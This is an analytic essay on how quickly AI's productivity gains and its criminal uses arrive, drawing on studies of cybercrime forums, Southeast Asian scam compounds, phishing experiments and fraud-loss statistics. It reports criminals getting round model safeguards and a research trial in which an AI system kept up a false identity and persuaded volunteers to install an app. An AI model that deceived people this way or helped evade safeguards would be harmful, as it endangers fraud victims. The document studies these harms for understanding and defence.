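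Furman sees a small effect of AI on productivity, though he calls the signs debatable. He told Yicai that AI might have added about 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019. Productivity growth has exceeded its old trend by 0.8 points a year for nearly seven years, or a little over five points in total, so on his estimate AI accounts for about a tenth of the acceleration. A small effect fits the evidence from companies better than a boom or no effect. By his account, most companies hardly use AI, some have become less productive because they pay people to experiment with it, and perhaps one in ten has worked out how to use it and gained a lot.

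The geekway blog post *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* reports that Brynjolfsson bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity would grow by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from 2020 through 2029. Growth so far has been fast enough that he would win even if it averaged only about 0.8 percent for the remaining years. But if other causes produced most of his lead, a win would be little evidence of AI's effect. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for lawmakers, began to assume that AI would raise output per worker. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that policies that rely on those gains will be much more expensive than expected if the gains don't come.

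### Why some benefits came quickly

Brynjolfsson told Marketplace (2025) that he expects AI to bring benefits much faster than electricity did, because people can use it without special hardware or skills. That is more true of a person with a laptop than of a factory. For example, a tenant who doesn't understand her lease can paste it into a chatbot, ask what happens if she moves out early, and read the clause it cites. She needs no budget or training, and nobody else has to change how they work.

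Benefits also came quickly in programming. A programmer can ask AI for a short piece of code, run it and see within seconds whether it works. McElheran and colleagues list software development and customer support among the narrow settings where researchers have already found productivity gains. In Yu and colleagues' data, 70 percent of large software and services companies had integrated AI deeply by 2025, while no company in materials or in food, beverages and tobacco had.

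AI's benefits may arrive fastest in mathematics. AI models now prove statements that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. If the model writes its proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can verify every logical step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but that is far less work than checking a long proof by hand. Every mathematician can then use the new theorem, even if it takes them years to understand the argument and longer to apply it outside mathematics.

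In all three cases, someone can check the result cheaply and few people have to coordinate. Cheap checking makes even an unreliable model useful. Suppose that a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of ten, and that the attempts are independent. In 50 attempts it will find at least one correct proof with a probability of

`1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%`

and the proof checker will pick it out. A factory can't use AI this way. If a system that sets the speed of a production line is wrong nine times out of ten, the factory has to scrap what it made nine times before it finds a good setting. A chatbot's medical advice is also harder to use than its advice on a lease, because the patient can't verify it by reading a clause.

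The need to coordinate explains why the same tool can help a person immediately but a company much later. According to a London School of Economics study cited by *Fortune*, employees in some professions may save a workday a week with AI. But if a programmer finishes a feature in one day instead of three and the security team takes two weeks to approve it, customers get it after 15 days instead of 17. The company gains more only when it changes how it approves code or gives the programmer other useful work. Yu and colleagues suggest such bottlenecks as one reason adoption hasn't raised revenue per employee. Security teams have reason to move slowly, since an AI system that wrongly blocks a program can stop a business from operating.

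The table compares five uses of AI on these points.

| Use | How someone checks the result | Who else has to change | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a lease | The tenant reads the clause | Nobody | Almost nothing |
| Writing a short program | The programmer runs it | Nobody, until others depend on it | Fitting it into a larger system |
| Proving a theorem | A proof checker verifies each step | Nobody | Understanding the proof and finding uses for it |
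| Running a production line | Managers watch output and defects for months | Managers, workers, sometimes suppliers | Building new routines without losing good old ones |
| Designing a drug | Doctors test it on patients | Regulators, doctors, insurers | Clinical trials and approval |

AI can propose a promising drug quickly, but nobody knows whether it is safe and works until people have taken it, and complementary investment can't remove the need for that testing. Doctors usually start with small groups to find a tolerable dose, then compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in much larger groups. If the disease progresses slowly, they may have to wait years to see a difference. Regulators then review the results before doctors can prescribe the drug.

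Suppose that a company needs four years to find a molecule, seven to test it and one to get it approved. If AI made the search four times as fast, the total would fall by only a quarter, from 12 years to nine. Even an instant search would leave eight years of testing and approval. AI might help more by choosing molecules that are less likely to fail. Each successful drug would take just as long to develop, but more drugs would succeed.

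The company's adoption lag may be short in this example, since its chemists could become good at using AI within months. Clinical trials would still take years, and this delay between using AI and benefiting from it affects the timing gap just as much. Some of that delay protects patients from drugs that are ineffective or harmful, so abolishing it would bring the benefits sooner but also cause some new harms.

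## Do criminals face the same adoption lags as firms?

Most criminals who discuss AI on internet forums seem to have found profiting from it about as hard as firms have. They adopted it early for spam, fake profiles and romance scams, where a bad result matters little to them, but it has changed hacking much less. The evidence comes from two studies of what criminals write to each other, and neither covers professional gangs or state-backed hackers well.

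### What a crime needs besides AI

A swindler who uses AI to imitate voices needs a bank account that the police can't trace to him, and someone to withdraw the victim's money before the bank freezes it. That person may steal the money. Jonathan Lusthaus, in *How Does the Business of Cybercrime Work?*, describes turning stolen money into usable cash as a trade of its own. Setting up these arrangements is complementary investment, just as changing a factory's layout is.

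Larger operations also need an organization. Lusthaus (2025) describes an industry of coders, managers, street criminals and protectors that has grown even though its members deeply distrust each other. Some work in groups that resemble companies, such as DarkSide, which attacked the American fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline in 2021 with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Much of the work is dull, and *Crime is boring* describes how criminals outsource maintenance to low-paid contractors.

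Criminals can buy tools and services instead of building their own. Early hacking tools were so hard to use that some sellers made a business of helping buyers set them up, according to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026). Sellers then found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge customers for the service. *Tracking the unseen* (2026), a report from the United Nations' crime research institute, UNICRI, credits this "cybercrime-as-a-service" with opening cybercrime to organized criminals who have little technical skill. Detroit Edison offered manufacturers similar help. Buying the service shortens the customer's adoption lag, but the seller still has to learn how to make it work.

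The table compares what a firm and a criminal group have to deal with when they start to use AI.

| | Firm | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Advertises jobs and trains people | Recruits people who may be thieves or informers |
| Money to invest | Profits, loans, shareholders | Mostly profits from earlier crimes |
| Infrastructure | Ordinary servers and accounts | Servers and accounts that providers keep shutting down |
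| Getting paid | A bank account | Money launderers, who take a share |
| Agreements with partners | Contracts and courts | Reputation, middlemen, threats |
| Approval | Managers, lawyers, security staff, sometimes regulators | Nobody outside the group |
| Old systems | Often many, and costly to replace | Few |
| Mistakes | Refunds, lawsuits, lost customers | Often no cost, unless they expose the group |

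### Why criminals might be as slow as firms

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den*, treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs who face the usual problems of starting a business. Hughes and colleagues divide this account into six stages. A gang that wanted to run romance scams with a chatbot might go through them like this:

1. **Preconditions.** People look for partners online, and chatbots can write like a person.
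2. **Barriers to entry.** The gang needs photographs, accounts on dating sites and someone who can set up the software.
3. **Pathways to scale.** With the chatbot, each member can keep up fifty conversations instead of five.
4. **Bottlenecks.** The gang's money launderer can handle only a few payments a week.
5. **Weak defenders.** The dating sites delete fake profiles too slowly to stop the gang.
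6. **Saturation.** So many gangs do the same that users grow suspicious and profits fall.

A chatbot that helps with the writing can let a scam gang hold fifty conversations with victims instead of five, but the gang still has to launder the money. If laundering already limited its earnings, the extra conversations won't increase them. A company has the same problem when its programmers write code faster than its security team can approve it.

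Criminals also have less money for experiments. On Light Blue Touchpaper, a University of Cambridge security research blog, the *Silicon den* team points out that a gang can't raise venture capital to develop a new idea. It has to invest out of its profits, and so tries to "run a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A reader commented that most businesses started on such budgets until about 30 years ago. He added that computing is now so cheap that if the police seize a gang's servers, the gang can quickly set up new ones with another credit card and the same scripts.

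Criminals may need little outside capital to buy AI, since a subscription to a good model can cost less than a day of a programmer's time. But outside capital also lets a company produce less for three years while it learns to use AI, if its shareholders or lenders are willing to wait. A gang that lives on each month's takings may give up before a new method becomes profitable.

Hughes and colleagues expect criminal innovations to fail more often than legal ones for other reasons too. Rival criminals prey on each other, the police arrest them, useful information spreads poorly, and legitimate technology companies hire away the best programmers. The researchers conclude that new criminal methods take a long time to mature, but note that criminals are good at adapting mature technology that others have developed. AI reaches criminals as a finished product, so their weakness at invention may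 not slow them down much.

The most prominent general case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site where academics review legal scholarship, gives the examples of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that uses the model (innovation), and the adoption of that tool by law firms in general (diffusion). According to Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor class most advances in generative AI so far as inventions, with diffusion still a long way off. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects the effects to unfold over decades.

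Narayanan and Kapoor's views on misuse don't depend on slow diffusion, so they don't imply that criminals will take decades to adopt AI too. In a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they explain that the essay makes separate arguments about slow effects on the labor market and about resilience to misuse, meaning defenses in many parts of society. They urge governments to invest heavily in these defenses now, because they consider it brittle to rely on keeping AI out of the wrong hands.

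How widely criminals have adopted AI is also a poor guide to harm, because even if only one gang in a hundred uses it well, that gang may defraud thousands of people. By contrast, most clients gain nothing when only one law firm in a hundred uses AI.

Tools that imitate voices and faces offer direct evidence of slow criminal adoption. Joshua Saxe writes in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that these tools are now essentially free and take no special skill to use. If criminals had lacked only access, there should have been a flood of such attacks, but Saxe sees attackers using the tools only sometimes. Although his evidence is a general impression rather than a count, it makes it hard to argue that cheap access by itself leads to rapid misuse.

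### Why criminals might be faster

A new criminal group has no old software to connect to a model and no long-serving staff to retrain. This should help it for the same reason that younger manufacturers lost less than older ones when they adopted AI. The group can also try a chatbot the same day without asking permission, while a bank employee who wants to answer customers with one may first have to persuade the legal department, the security team and whoever buys software.

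Criminals can also start while a model is still unreliable. Suppose that each attempt to use it costs c, earns G if it works and loses L if it fails, and that it works with probability p. The attempt is worth making if

`pG − (1 − p)L > c`

which is the same as

`p > (c + L)/(G + L)`

Suppose each attempt costs $1 and earns $100 when it works. If a wrong answer also costs a firm $300 in refunds and lost business, the firm should wait until the model is right about 75 percent of the time. A swindler who loses nothing more when a stranger ignores his message can start once 1 percent of his attempts work. As models improve, they will become good enough for the swindler long before they are good enough for the firm, even if both gain access on the same day and are equally skilled.

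The swindler's advantage shrinks if he loses money when he fails. If each failed message lost him an account that cost $20 to replace, the success rate he needs to break even would rise from 1 percent to 17.5 percent. Dating sites and phone companies can therefore delay criminals' adoption of AI by banning them quickly, even if the models work as well as before.

Criminals can also choose their victims, whereas a bank's chatbot has to cope with every customer, including those who are angry, confused or hard to understand. A criminal can ignore everyone who doesn't respond as he hopes, and a hacker can look for organizations that are easy to break into. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes many such organizations, which depend on old software and have too few security staff.

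Government security agencies take the danger of fast adoption seriously. In June 2026 the agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, attributes the warning to the view that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors and that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking capabilities away from them.

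Criminals' advantages are greatest when they can test a method by committing the crime, as when they message a stranger. These advantages don't help a gang find a launderer it can trust, and a gang can't safely use trial and error to learn whether a recruit works for the police. If both sets of arguments are right, criminals should adopt AI quickly for work they can do alone and discard when it fails, and more slowly for work that requires partners or dependable software.

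### What criminals wrote on forums up to the end of 2025

Hughes and colleagues looked for evidence in CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from forums about hacking, fraud and similar activities. They searched for words such as "GPT", "prompt" and "model", and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 10, 2025.

They read 3,203 of these threads closely: 300 drawn at random across forums and dates, 300 drawn from topics identified by a statistical program, and 2,603 that a language model had flagged as being about coding or hacking with AI. About four in five of the flagged threads were relevant, but the model almost always misclassified what people in them said about AI. Its selection was also unrepresentative of the forums, because it consisted largely of long discussions about programming. In the random threads, other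 uses of AI were far more common.

The researchers found little sign that AI had disrupted hacking. They found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new security flaw, and no serious malware for sale with AI built in. Skilled programmers saved time, mostly on ordinary tasks they would previously have searched the web for, though many of them were describing their legal jobs or hobbies. Beginners gained little because they couldn't tell which part of the code was wrong or what to ask the model to fix.

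Beginners also had an easier option in the ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums. The people who write them often give them away once they become less effective. Someone who uses one of these scripts instead of a chatbot isn't necessarily slow to adopt AI. AI may give him little uplift, meaning little ability he didn't already have. He differs from a manufacturer that could gain a lot from AI but hasn't yet reorganized.

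Chatbots built for criminals disappointed their users as well. Sellers advertised them as free of the safeguards in mainstream models, and the press covered them widely. Most forum posts about them either asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. When one of these products left the market, its self-described developers conceded that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

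Criminals who used mainstream models had to get around the safeguards themselves. From late 2024 they complained that workarounds were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Models they could run on their own computers didn't have this problem, but they were slower and less capable and required expensive hardware. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards do hinder large-scale misuse by beginners, even though a determined person can evade them. They are otherwise sharply critical of the AI industry, so they had no obvious reason to favor that conclusion.

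AI spread more readily among people who already produced things in bulk. Spam website operators used it to fill pages with text and attract advertising money. Others used it to make social media bots behave less predictably, so that they would be harder for platforms to detect. By the second quarter of 2023, one seller was offering AI-made nude images of real people for a dollar each. This crime had a very short adoption lag and needed almost no complements, because the image was the whole product.

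Romance scammers used AI to write messages, produce pictures and imitate voices. One of them said he started with faked images and then used his earnings to buy a computer and better software. By early 2025 he could reply to victims in a cloned voice and, in a few cases, hold a live video call with a false face. His account may be exaggerated, but it is consistent with the idea that criminals have to pay for each new tool with money from earlier scams.

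Few people reported earning much. Several money-making schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, and the operators still had to edit the text and manage the accounts by hand. One forum member guessed that if 5,000 people copied a scheme based on an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail. Spammers complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors. Some romance scammers thought potential victims had become warier or were talking to chatbots instead. A few went back to slower, more personal conversations, which earned more per victim.

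The researchers interpret silence on the forums in two ways. They take the lack of talk about AI in hacking as a sign that few people had found good uses for it. But when talk about automatically written articles declined after an early peak, they suggested that the method might have become routine. The two readings can be reconciled, because article writers shared advice before they fell quiet, while hackers never shared such advice about AI. Still, a method can be in wide use after people have stopped discussing it.

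### Why many criminals held back

The second study, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), dealt more directly with what put criminals off using AI. The researchers worked with Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal forums, to search for discussions of malicious uses of AI between January and July 2025. The search returned 12,707 threads. After removing irrelevant ones and excluding some topics, such as pornographic images and automated cryptocurrency trading, they kept 163 conversations from 21 forums, with 1,661 contributors.

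Some of these forums admit only people invited or vetted by existing members, so the study includes more experienced criminals than a study of open forums would. The researchers judged that nearly a third of the conversations showed high technical expertise. Even so, they concluded that criminal use of AI was at a stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025, and that only a small group had real expertise.

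Criminals expressed doubts about AI that would be familiar in many offices. The most common was that its abilities were exaggerated. Forum contributors complained that it wrote unreliable code and couldn't handle complex tasks, and some thought it gave beginners false confidence. Others objected that the forums were filling up with poor AI-written posts.

Other worries had more to do with crime. Experienced members assumed that AI companies monitored conversations and cooperated with the police, and they warned each other not to reveal anything that could identify them. They didn't trust criminal suppliers either, because a chatbot made for criminals could be a police trap, or its developer could have built in a hidden way to take whatever its users stole. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 such products in 50 threads, but only six came up more than twice, and members dismissed several as scams.

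A firm can read independent reviews before it buys software and ask for a refund or sue if the software is bad, but a criminal who buys badly may lose his money, his stolen data and his freedom, so he has good reason to wait until someone he trusts has tried it. Dupont and colleagues propose the term "change retardants" for forces like these that slow the spread of a criminal innovation, and their examples include rumors and the fear of arrest.

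In March 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, users of the cybercrime forum Exploit asked for a section devoted to AI, and one complained that they were lagging behind. The administrators created it. In the conversations Dupont and colleagues read, people had more promising ideas for fraud than for malicious software. They discussed synthetic voices for scam call centers, assistants to suggest arguments to human callers, and spam varied enough to get past filters. These were mostly plans and advertisements, so they show where criminals hoped to use AI rather than how well it worked.

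### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later added data up to July 10, 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. The main change was that in January criminals began to adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on a large scale for programming, at about the same time as legitimate software companies.

Criminals' and companies' use of AI took off at about the same time, which suggests that neither group had been held back mainly by its own preparations. If criminals had needed a year more or a year less than companies to reorganize, their use should have taken off at a different time. Better models probably started the rise in both cases, so a supplier that improves its model shortens the adoption lag for criminals as well as firms.

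Wider use didn't make most of the criminals rich. They used Claude for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, rather than for anything specific to hacking. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get useful results, and others found they could no longer maintain the programs they had built. In a typical thread, someone announced a finished project and later complained that it made no money. Prices for programming work on the forums fell, so some of the benefit went to customers instead of the programmers.

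There were also early signs of new complements. Forum members advertised and asked for "skills", sets of instructions that prepare a model for a particular kind of task. A skill can work as a packaged tool because it gives the buyer someone else's know-how. Some people used AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, for dull administrative work and running bots. Demand also grew for large banks of mobile phones, which let their owners run many accounts without platforms linking them. A criminal who automates his accounts with AI may therefore have to buy more equipment than before.

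Hughes and colleagues found no evidence of major disruption to the hacking side of the criminal economy up to mid-2026. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a press release about the study, sums up its message to industry as "don't panic yet". According to the release, a more immediate danger is that companies will adopt AI agents with poor security, which criminals could then attack with little effort or skill. Such harms can't occur before firms adopt AI, but they could follow very soon afterwards, because the firm would already have made most of the investment that the attacker needs.

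### Whom the forums leave out

Forum posts are better evidence about small-time criminals than about professional gangs. Hughes and colleagues used forums that anyone can join, and they acknowledge that larger groups may behave differently and that some communities may have moved to private channels. Dupont and colleagues had access to more exclusive forums, but they point out that members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves. Security analysts posing as criminals also wrote an unknown number of the posts that Dupont and colleagues read.

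Talk is also an unreliable measure of use. People who sell AI tools have a reason to exaggerate, and those who profit from using them have a reason to keep quiet. Even honest users can be wrong about whether AI helps them. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment with early-2025 tools in which software developers expected AI to make them faster but took 19 percent longer with it.

The researchers reply that if criminals had found powerful new uses for AI, someone would have started selling tools and guides. This is persuasive for small-time crime, where selling a method often earns more than using it, but less so for a gang that can earn millions from a method as long as its rivals and the police don't know about it.

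Professional gangs might also have shorter adoption lags than forum members. They already have launderers, servers and staff, so they could add AI to a working operation. Governments can also give state-backed hackers research money, which removes one of the main obstacles in the evolutionary account of crime. Both studies mention reports that, by late 2025, such hackers had used AI to coordinate attacks.

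Both samples end before autumn 2026, when cyberattacks by people using AI agents rose sharply. The forum data can't show whether ordinary members had learned to use AI effectively by then, or whether the attackers had never discussed their methods there.

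## How soon has AI added to fraud?

Fraudsters were using AI every day within about two years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but it is much less clear how much AI has added to the amount they steal. Reported losses in the United States grew faster in the two years before the release than in the three years after it, and in Britain they have hardly grown.

One would expect fraudsters to adopt AI quickly, because they work with messages, voices, pictures and translations, all of which ordinary AI models can produce. Large gangs already had everything else they needed, so AI makes one input cheaper or better without changing the rest of their business.

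### The scam compounds of Southeast Asia

The clearest example is romance-baiting, in which a stranger befriends someone by text over weeks or months and then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates run these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers whom they threaten with violence. Gressel, Pankajashkan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Most were low-level workers, but 30 were more senior, such as managers and money launderers. The researchers also identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines.

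The companies inside the compounds have personnel departments, quotas and training courses. New workers receive scripts, a false identity and instructions for handling doubts. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent did nothing but find targets and win their trust. They then had to hand the victims over to senior staff, who took the money. The scripts, the training and this division of labor are intangible capital, and a syndicate that already had them could add a chatbot without redesigning anything.

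The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to polish drafts, translate messages and suggest replies. They were already copying and pasting from scripts, so copying from a chatbot was a small change. The researchers found the 34 through charities and personal contacts, so the group may not be typical, but since all of them reported using ChatGPT, use was probably not rare. Some compounds may have started using it well before late 2024.

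The compounds had not reorganized around AI, though. Fewer than 35 percent of the insiders described trials in which one worker used AI to talk to several victims at once, and none reported a system that won a victim's trust without a human operator. Mill owners had similarly replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts, but the compounds had a different reason. Insiders said that trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model. Cheaper models would weaken that reason, and so would police raids, because software doesn't have to be housed in a compound as workers do.

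Senior staff also handled the final stage themselves, because a clumsy request for money, unlike a clumsy first message, could waste weeks of work and lose a victim who was about to hand over $100,000.

### Can AI deceive people as well as a person can?

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could win someone's trust on its own. Their 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, texted for a week with two strangers they believed were both people. One was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI system built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On the last day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Forty-six percent of the volunteers (about ten) did so for the AI, and 18 percent (about four) did so for the person. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it at least 70 percent of their messages.

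A difference of six people is weak evidence. The AI recommended a productivity app and the person a puzzle app, so the apps themselves may explain some of the difference. The human partners weren't experienced swindlers, and the volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas most people can ignore a text from a stranger. Nobody asked the volunteers for money. The trial does establish that an AI system could keep up a false identity for a week with people who had no reason to expect one.

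Studies of phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to get people to click a link or reveal a password, have involved many more people. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent harmless imitation phishing emails to 7,741 addresses at a university as part of its security training. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, ran an experiment with 101 participants. The table shows how many recipients clicked.

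| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Control or generic | 12% | 4.1% (by a person), 3.7% (by AI) |
| Personalized by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalized by a person | 54% | 24.2% |
| Personalized by AI with human help | 56% | Not tested |

In both studies, AI-personalized emails did much better than the baseline, but the results differ on whether AI matches a skilled person. The smaller study had only about 25 people in each group, so the true rate behind a result of 54 percent could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 73 percent. In the larger one, people wrote only 100 of the personalized emails, but the gap between 10 and 24 percent is too wide to be explained by chance. Czybik and colleagues chose fairly small models that run on a single machine, and a stronger model might have done better.

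AI's advantage in that study was its low cost. People needed nearly 12 hours to write the 100 emails and got 24 clicks, or half an hour of work per click. The AI emails cost about three cents each and one in ten got a click, so a click cost about 30 cents. To match that, a human writer would have to earn roughly 60 cents an hour. A compound that holds its workers by force might pay that little, which makes the insiders' remark about cheap labor easier to believe. The comparison also assumes that targets are plentiful. A gang with only a few valuable targets would still do better with a human writer, because the human emails got clicks more often.

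The researchers measured only clicks, and they had the university's spam filter let the emails through. The filter might not have stopped many anyway, because when the researchers tested the university's security systems on the attacks, the systems flagged one email out of 3,949. An earlier field study, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), also recorded whether recipients entered data, and found that AI-written and human-written emails were about equally effective. None of these experiments measured how much money a gang would make, or how much better AI is than the scripts gangs already have.

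### How much fraud involves AI?

AI was writing 51 percent of spam by April 2025, according to Columbia Engineering's summary of a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda. Channel Insider puts the share at 14 percent for business email compromise, in which a swindler poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to make a payment. Each of these emails has to suit one company and its habits, so a swindler saves less by automating it. The study's lead author said that attackers mainly used AI to remove errors and had not changed their strategies. Much of the spam would presumably have been sent without AI.

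Official counts of AI-related fraud are new. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 AI-related complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $893 million. Those complaints were about 2 percent of the total, and the losses were about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion lost overall. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. The widely publicized scams that imitate a relative or friend in distress accounted for a little over $5 million.

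The true number of cases is certainly higher, because many victims don't realize that AI was involved. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, or 0.5 percent, mentioned AI, although AI was writing about 14 percent of such emails. If AI wrote the same share of the emails that succeeded, victims noticed it in roughly one case out of 25.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI figure. The group's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, because both estimates are adjusted for victims who don't report. The adjustment therefore adds no information about AI's share.

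Even a better count would not show how much of the money was stolen because of AI. If a scammer uses a chatbot to correct his grammar and then steals $50,000, the whole sum counts as AI-related, but he might have stolen it without the chatbot. AI's uplift is only the amount he would not have stolen without it.

### Losses before and after generative AI

One way around the problem is to check whether losses began to grow faster once generative AI was available. The table compares losses reported to the FBI with those in the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade association, compiles from its members' records. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of 2022, so 2022 is effectively the last year without it.

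| Year | Internet crime, US | Change | Payment fraud, UK | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | £1.20 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% | £1.31 billion | +9% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% | £1.21 billion | −8% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% | £1.17 billion | −4% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% | £1.23 billion | +5% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% | £1.28 billion | +4% |

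American losses grew by an average of 57 percent a year from 2020 to 2022 and 27 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. The yearly increase in dollars was similar, at about $3 billion in the first period and $3.5 billion in the second. Losses had already more than doubled in the first period, so their doubling in the second is not enough to show that AI was the cause.

AI may still have had an effect. The pandemic probably inflated the earlier growth, and without AI the later growth might have slowed further. But the way losses grew suggests other causes as well. The FBI received about 27 percent more complaints in 2025 than in 2020, while the average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $20,699. If AI had mainly helped gangs contact more people, the number of victims would probably have risen more.

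The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects fraud reports from American consumers, has similar figures. People reported losing about $16 billion in 2025, some 25 percent more than in 2024. An FTC official quoted by The Daily Hodl (2026) said that reported losses had risen nearly 430 percent since 2020, largely because many more people reported losing $100,000 or more. About half of the 2025 total came from investment scams, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. The compounds specialize in these scams, and they can take very large sums through cryptocurrency, which is involved in more than half of the losses reported to the FBI. AI may have helped to persuade people to hand over more money, but a syndicate could also have raised its average takings just by moving into investment scams.

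Even the trend in reported losses is hard to interpret, because most victims never report. The FTC estimates that fraud in 2024 could have cost as much as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. When reports cover such a small part of the total, a modest change in victims' willingness to report can look like a change in the amount of fraud.

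Britain is a useful comparison because fraudsters there can use the same models in the same language. British losses in 2025 were only 6 percent higher than in 2022 and remained below their 2021 peak. The two countries' figures don't measure the same thing, since UK Finance counts only payment fraud that its members record. But if access to AI were enough to raise losses sharply, British losses should have risen sharply too.

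The British figures also show lower losses from some of the types of scam that seem best suited to AI. Losses to swindlers who posed as a company's chief executive fell to £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021. Losses to people posing as police or bank staff fell to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020. A convincing copy of a voice should make both scams easier. But losses to investment scams, at £221.5 million, and romance scams, at £39.2 million, were the highest recorded.

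UK Finance attributes the difference to what a bank can check. A customer who believes she is paying her solicitor may stop when the bank warns her that the name on the account doesn't match, but one who trusts the person she is paying will probably ignore the warning. Investment and romance scams can also take years to be discovered, so some of the losses counted in 2025 come from scams that began before AI was of much use to criminals.

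### What still holds fraud back

Difficulty getting the money out still appears to limit fraud. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, reports in UK Finance's publication that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62 percent in 2025. Reported activity by money mules, people who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts, rose by only 16 percent. Across the industry, confirmed cases in which customers were tricked into sending money rose by 7 percent. BioCatch has an interest in making the threat look serious, and its figures cover fewer institutions than the industry's. Still, the figures are what one would expect if it had become easier to approach victims but not much easier to collect money from them.

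Money mules are hard to replace with software because somebody has to hold a bank-approved account. British banks and police disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025. BioCatch warns that criminals now use AI-made faces and documents to pass identity checks when opening accounts. If that became reliable, it would help gangs more than better scam messages would, because it would ease the shortage of accounts.

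One-time passcodes limit what a thief can do with a stolen card number. Criminals get around them by talking customers into revealing the codes, but the average loss per case of card fraud in Britain still fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. The total stolen fell 11 percent between 2018 and 2025, even though the number of cases rose 44 percent.

British banks stopped 70 pence of every pound that criminals tried to take without the customer's authorization in 2025, or £1.68 billion. For online, telephone and mobile banking, the share rose from 65 percent to 70 percent in a year. These figures reflect the combined effect of passcodes, software, staff training and every other defense, so they don't show how quickly banks adopted AI detection or how much it contributed. They also exclude scams in which customers authorize the payment, which accounted for all of the increase in British losses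 in 2025.

Tests of AI detection show why those scams are harder to stop. In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues with 381 emails, a language model detected 97 percent of the phishing and raised no false alarms. Gressel and colleagues gave three widely used filters 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations from the stage before anyone mentions money, and none correctly identified any of them. Meta's filter caught nearly all of a set of tax scams, which use threats and urgency, but the early messages in a romance-baiting scam look like friendly conversation. A bank has a better chance of noticing the scam when the payments start, though the first payments are often too small to stand out.

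Phone companies and website operators can see parts of a scam that a bank can't. According to UK Finance, 66 percent of British scams in which the victim authorizes the payment begin online and another 17 percent begin by phone or text. Mobile networks now send banks real-time warnings through a scheme called Scams Signal. In a trial with a large online platform, sharing intelligence raised detection of fraudulent advertisements by 30 percent. The trial didn't measure money saved, and neither scheme's results separate the effect of AI from that of sharing data.

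British law requires banks to reimburse many fraud victims but places no such duty on technology and telephone companies. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, wants those companies to share the cost. That would benefit its members, but its point about incentives is sound, because a bank that has to refund a customer has a direct reason to pay for better detection.

### Did the harm come first?

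The gap in timing between AI's harms and its benefits depends on the stage of adoption. When a worker in a scam compound asked ChatGPT to make a message sound more natural, he was using it as many office workers did for their emails. Neither use needed much preparation, so at that stage the harm and the benefit came at almost the same time.

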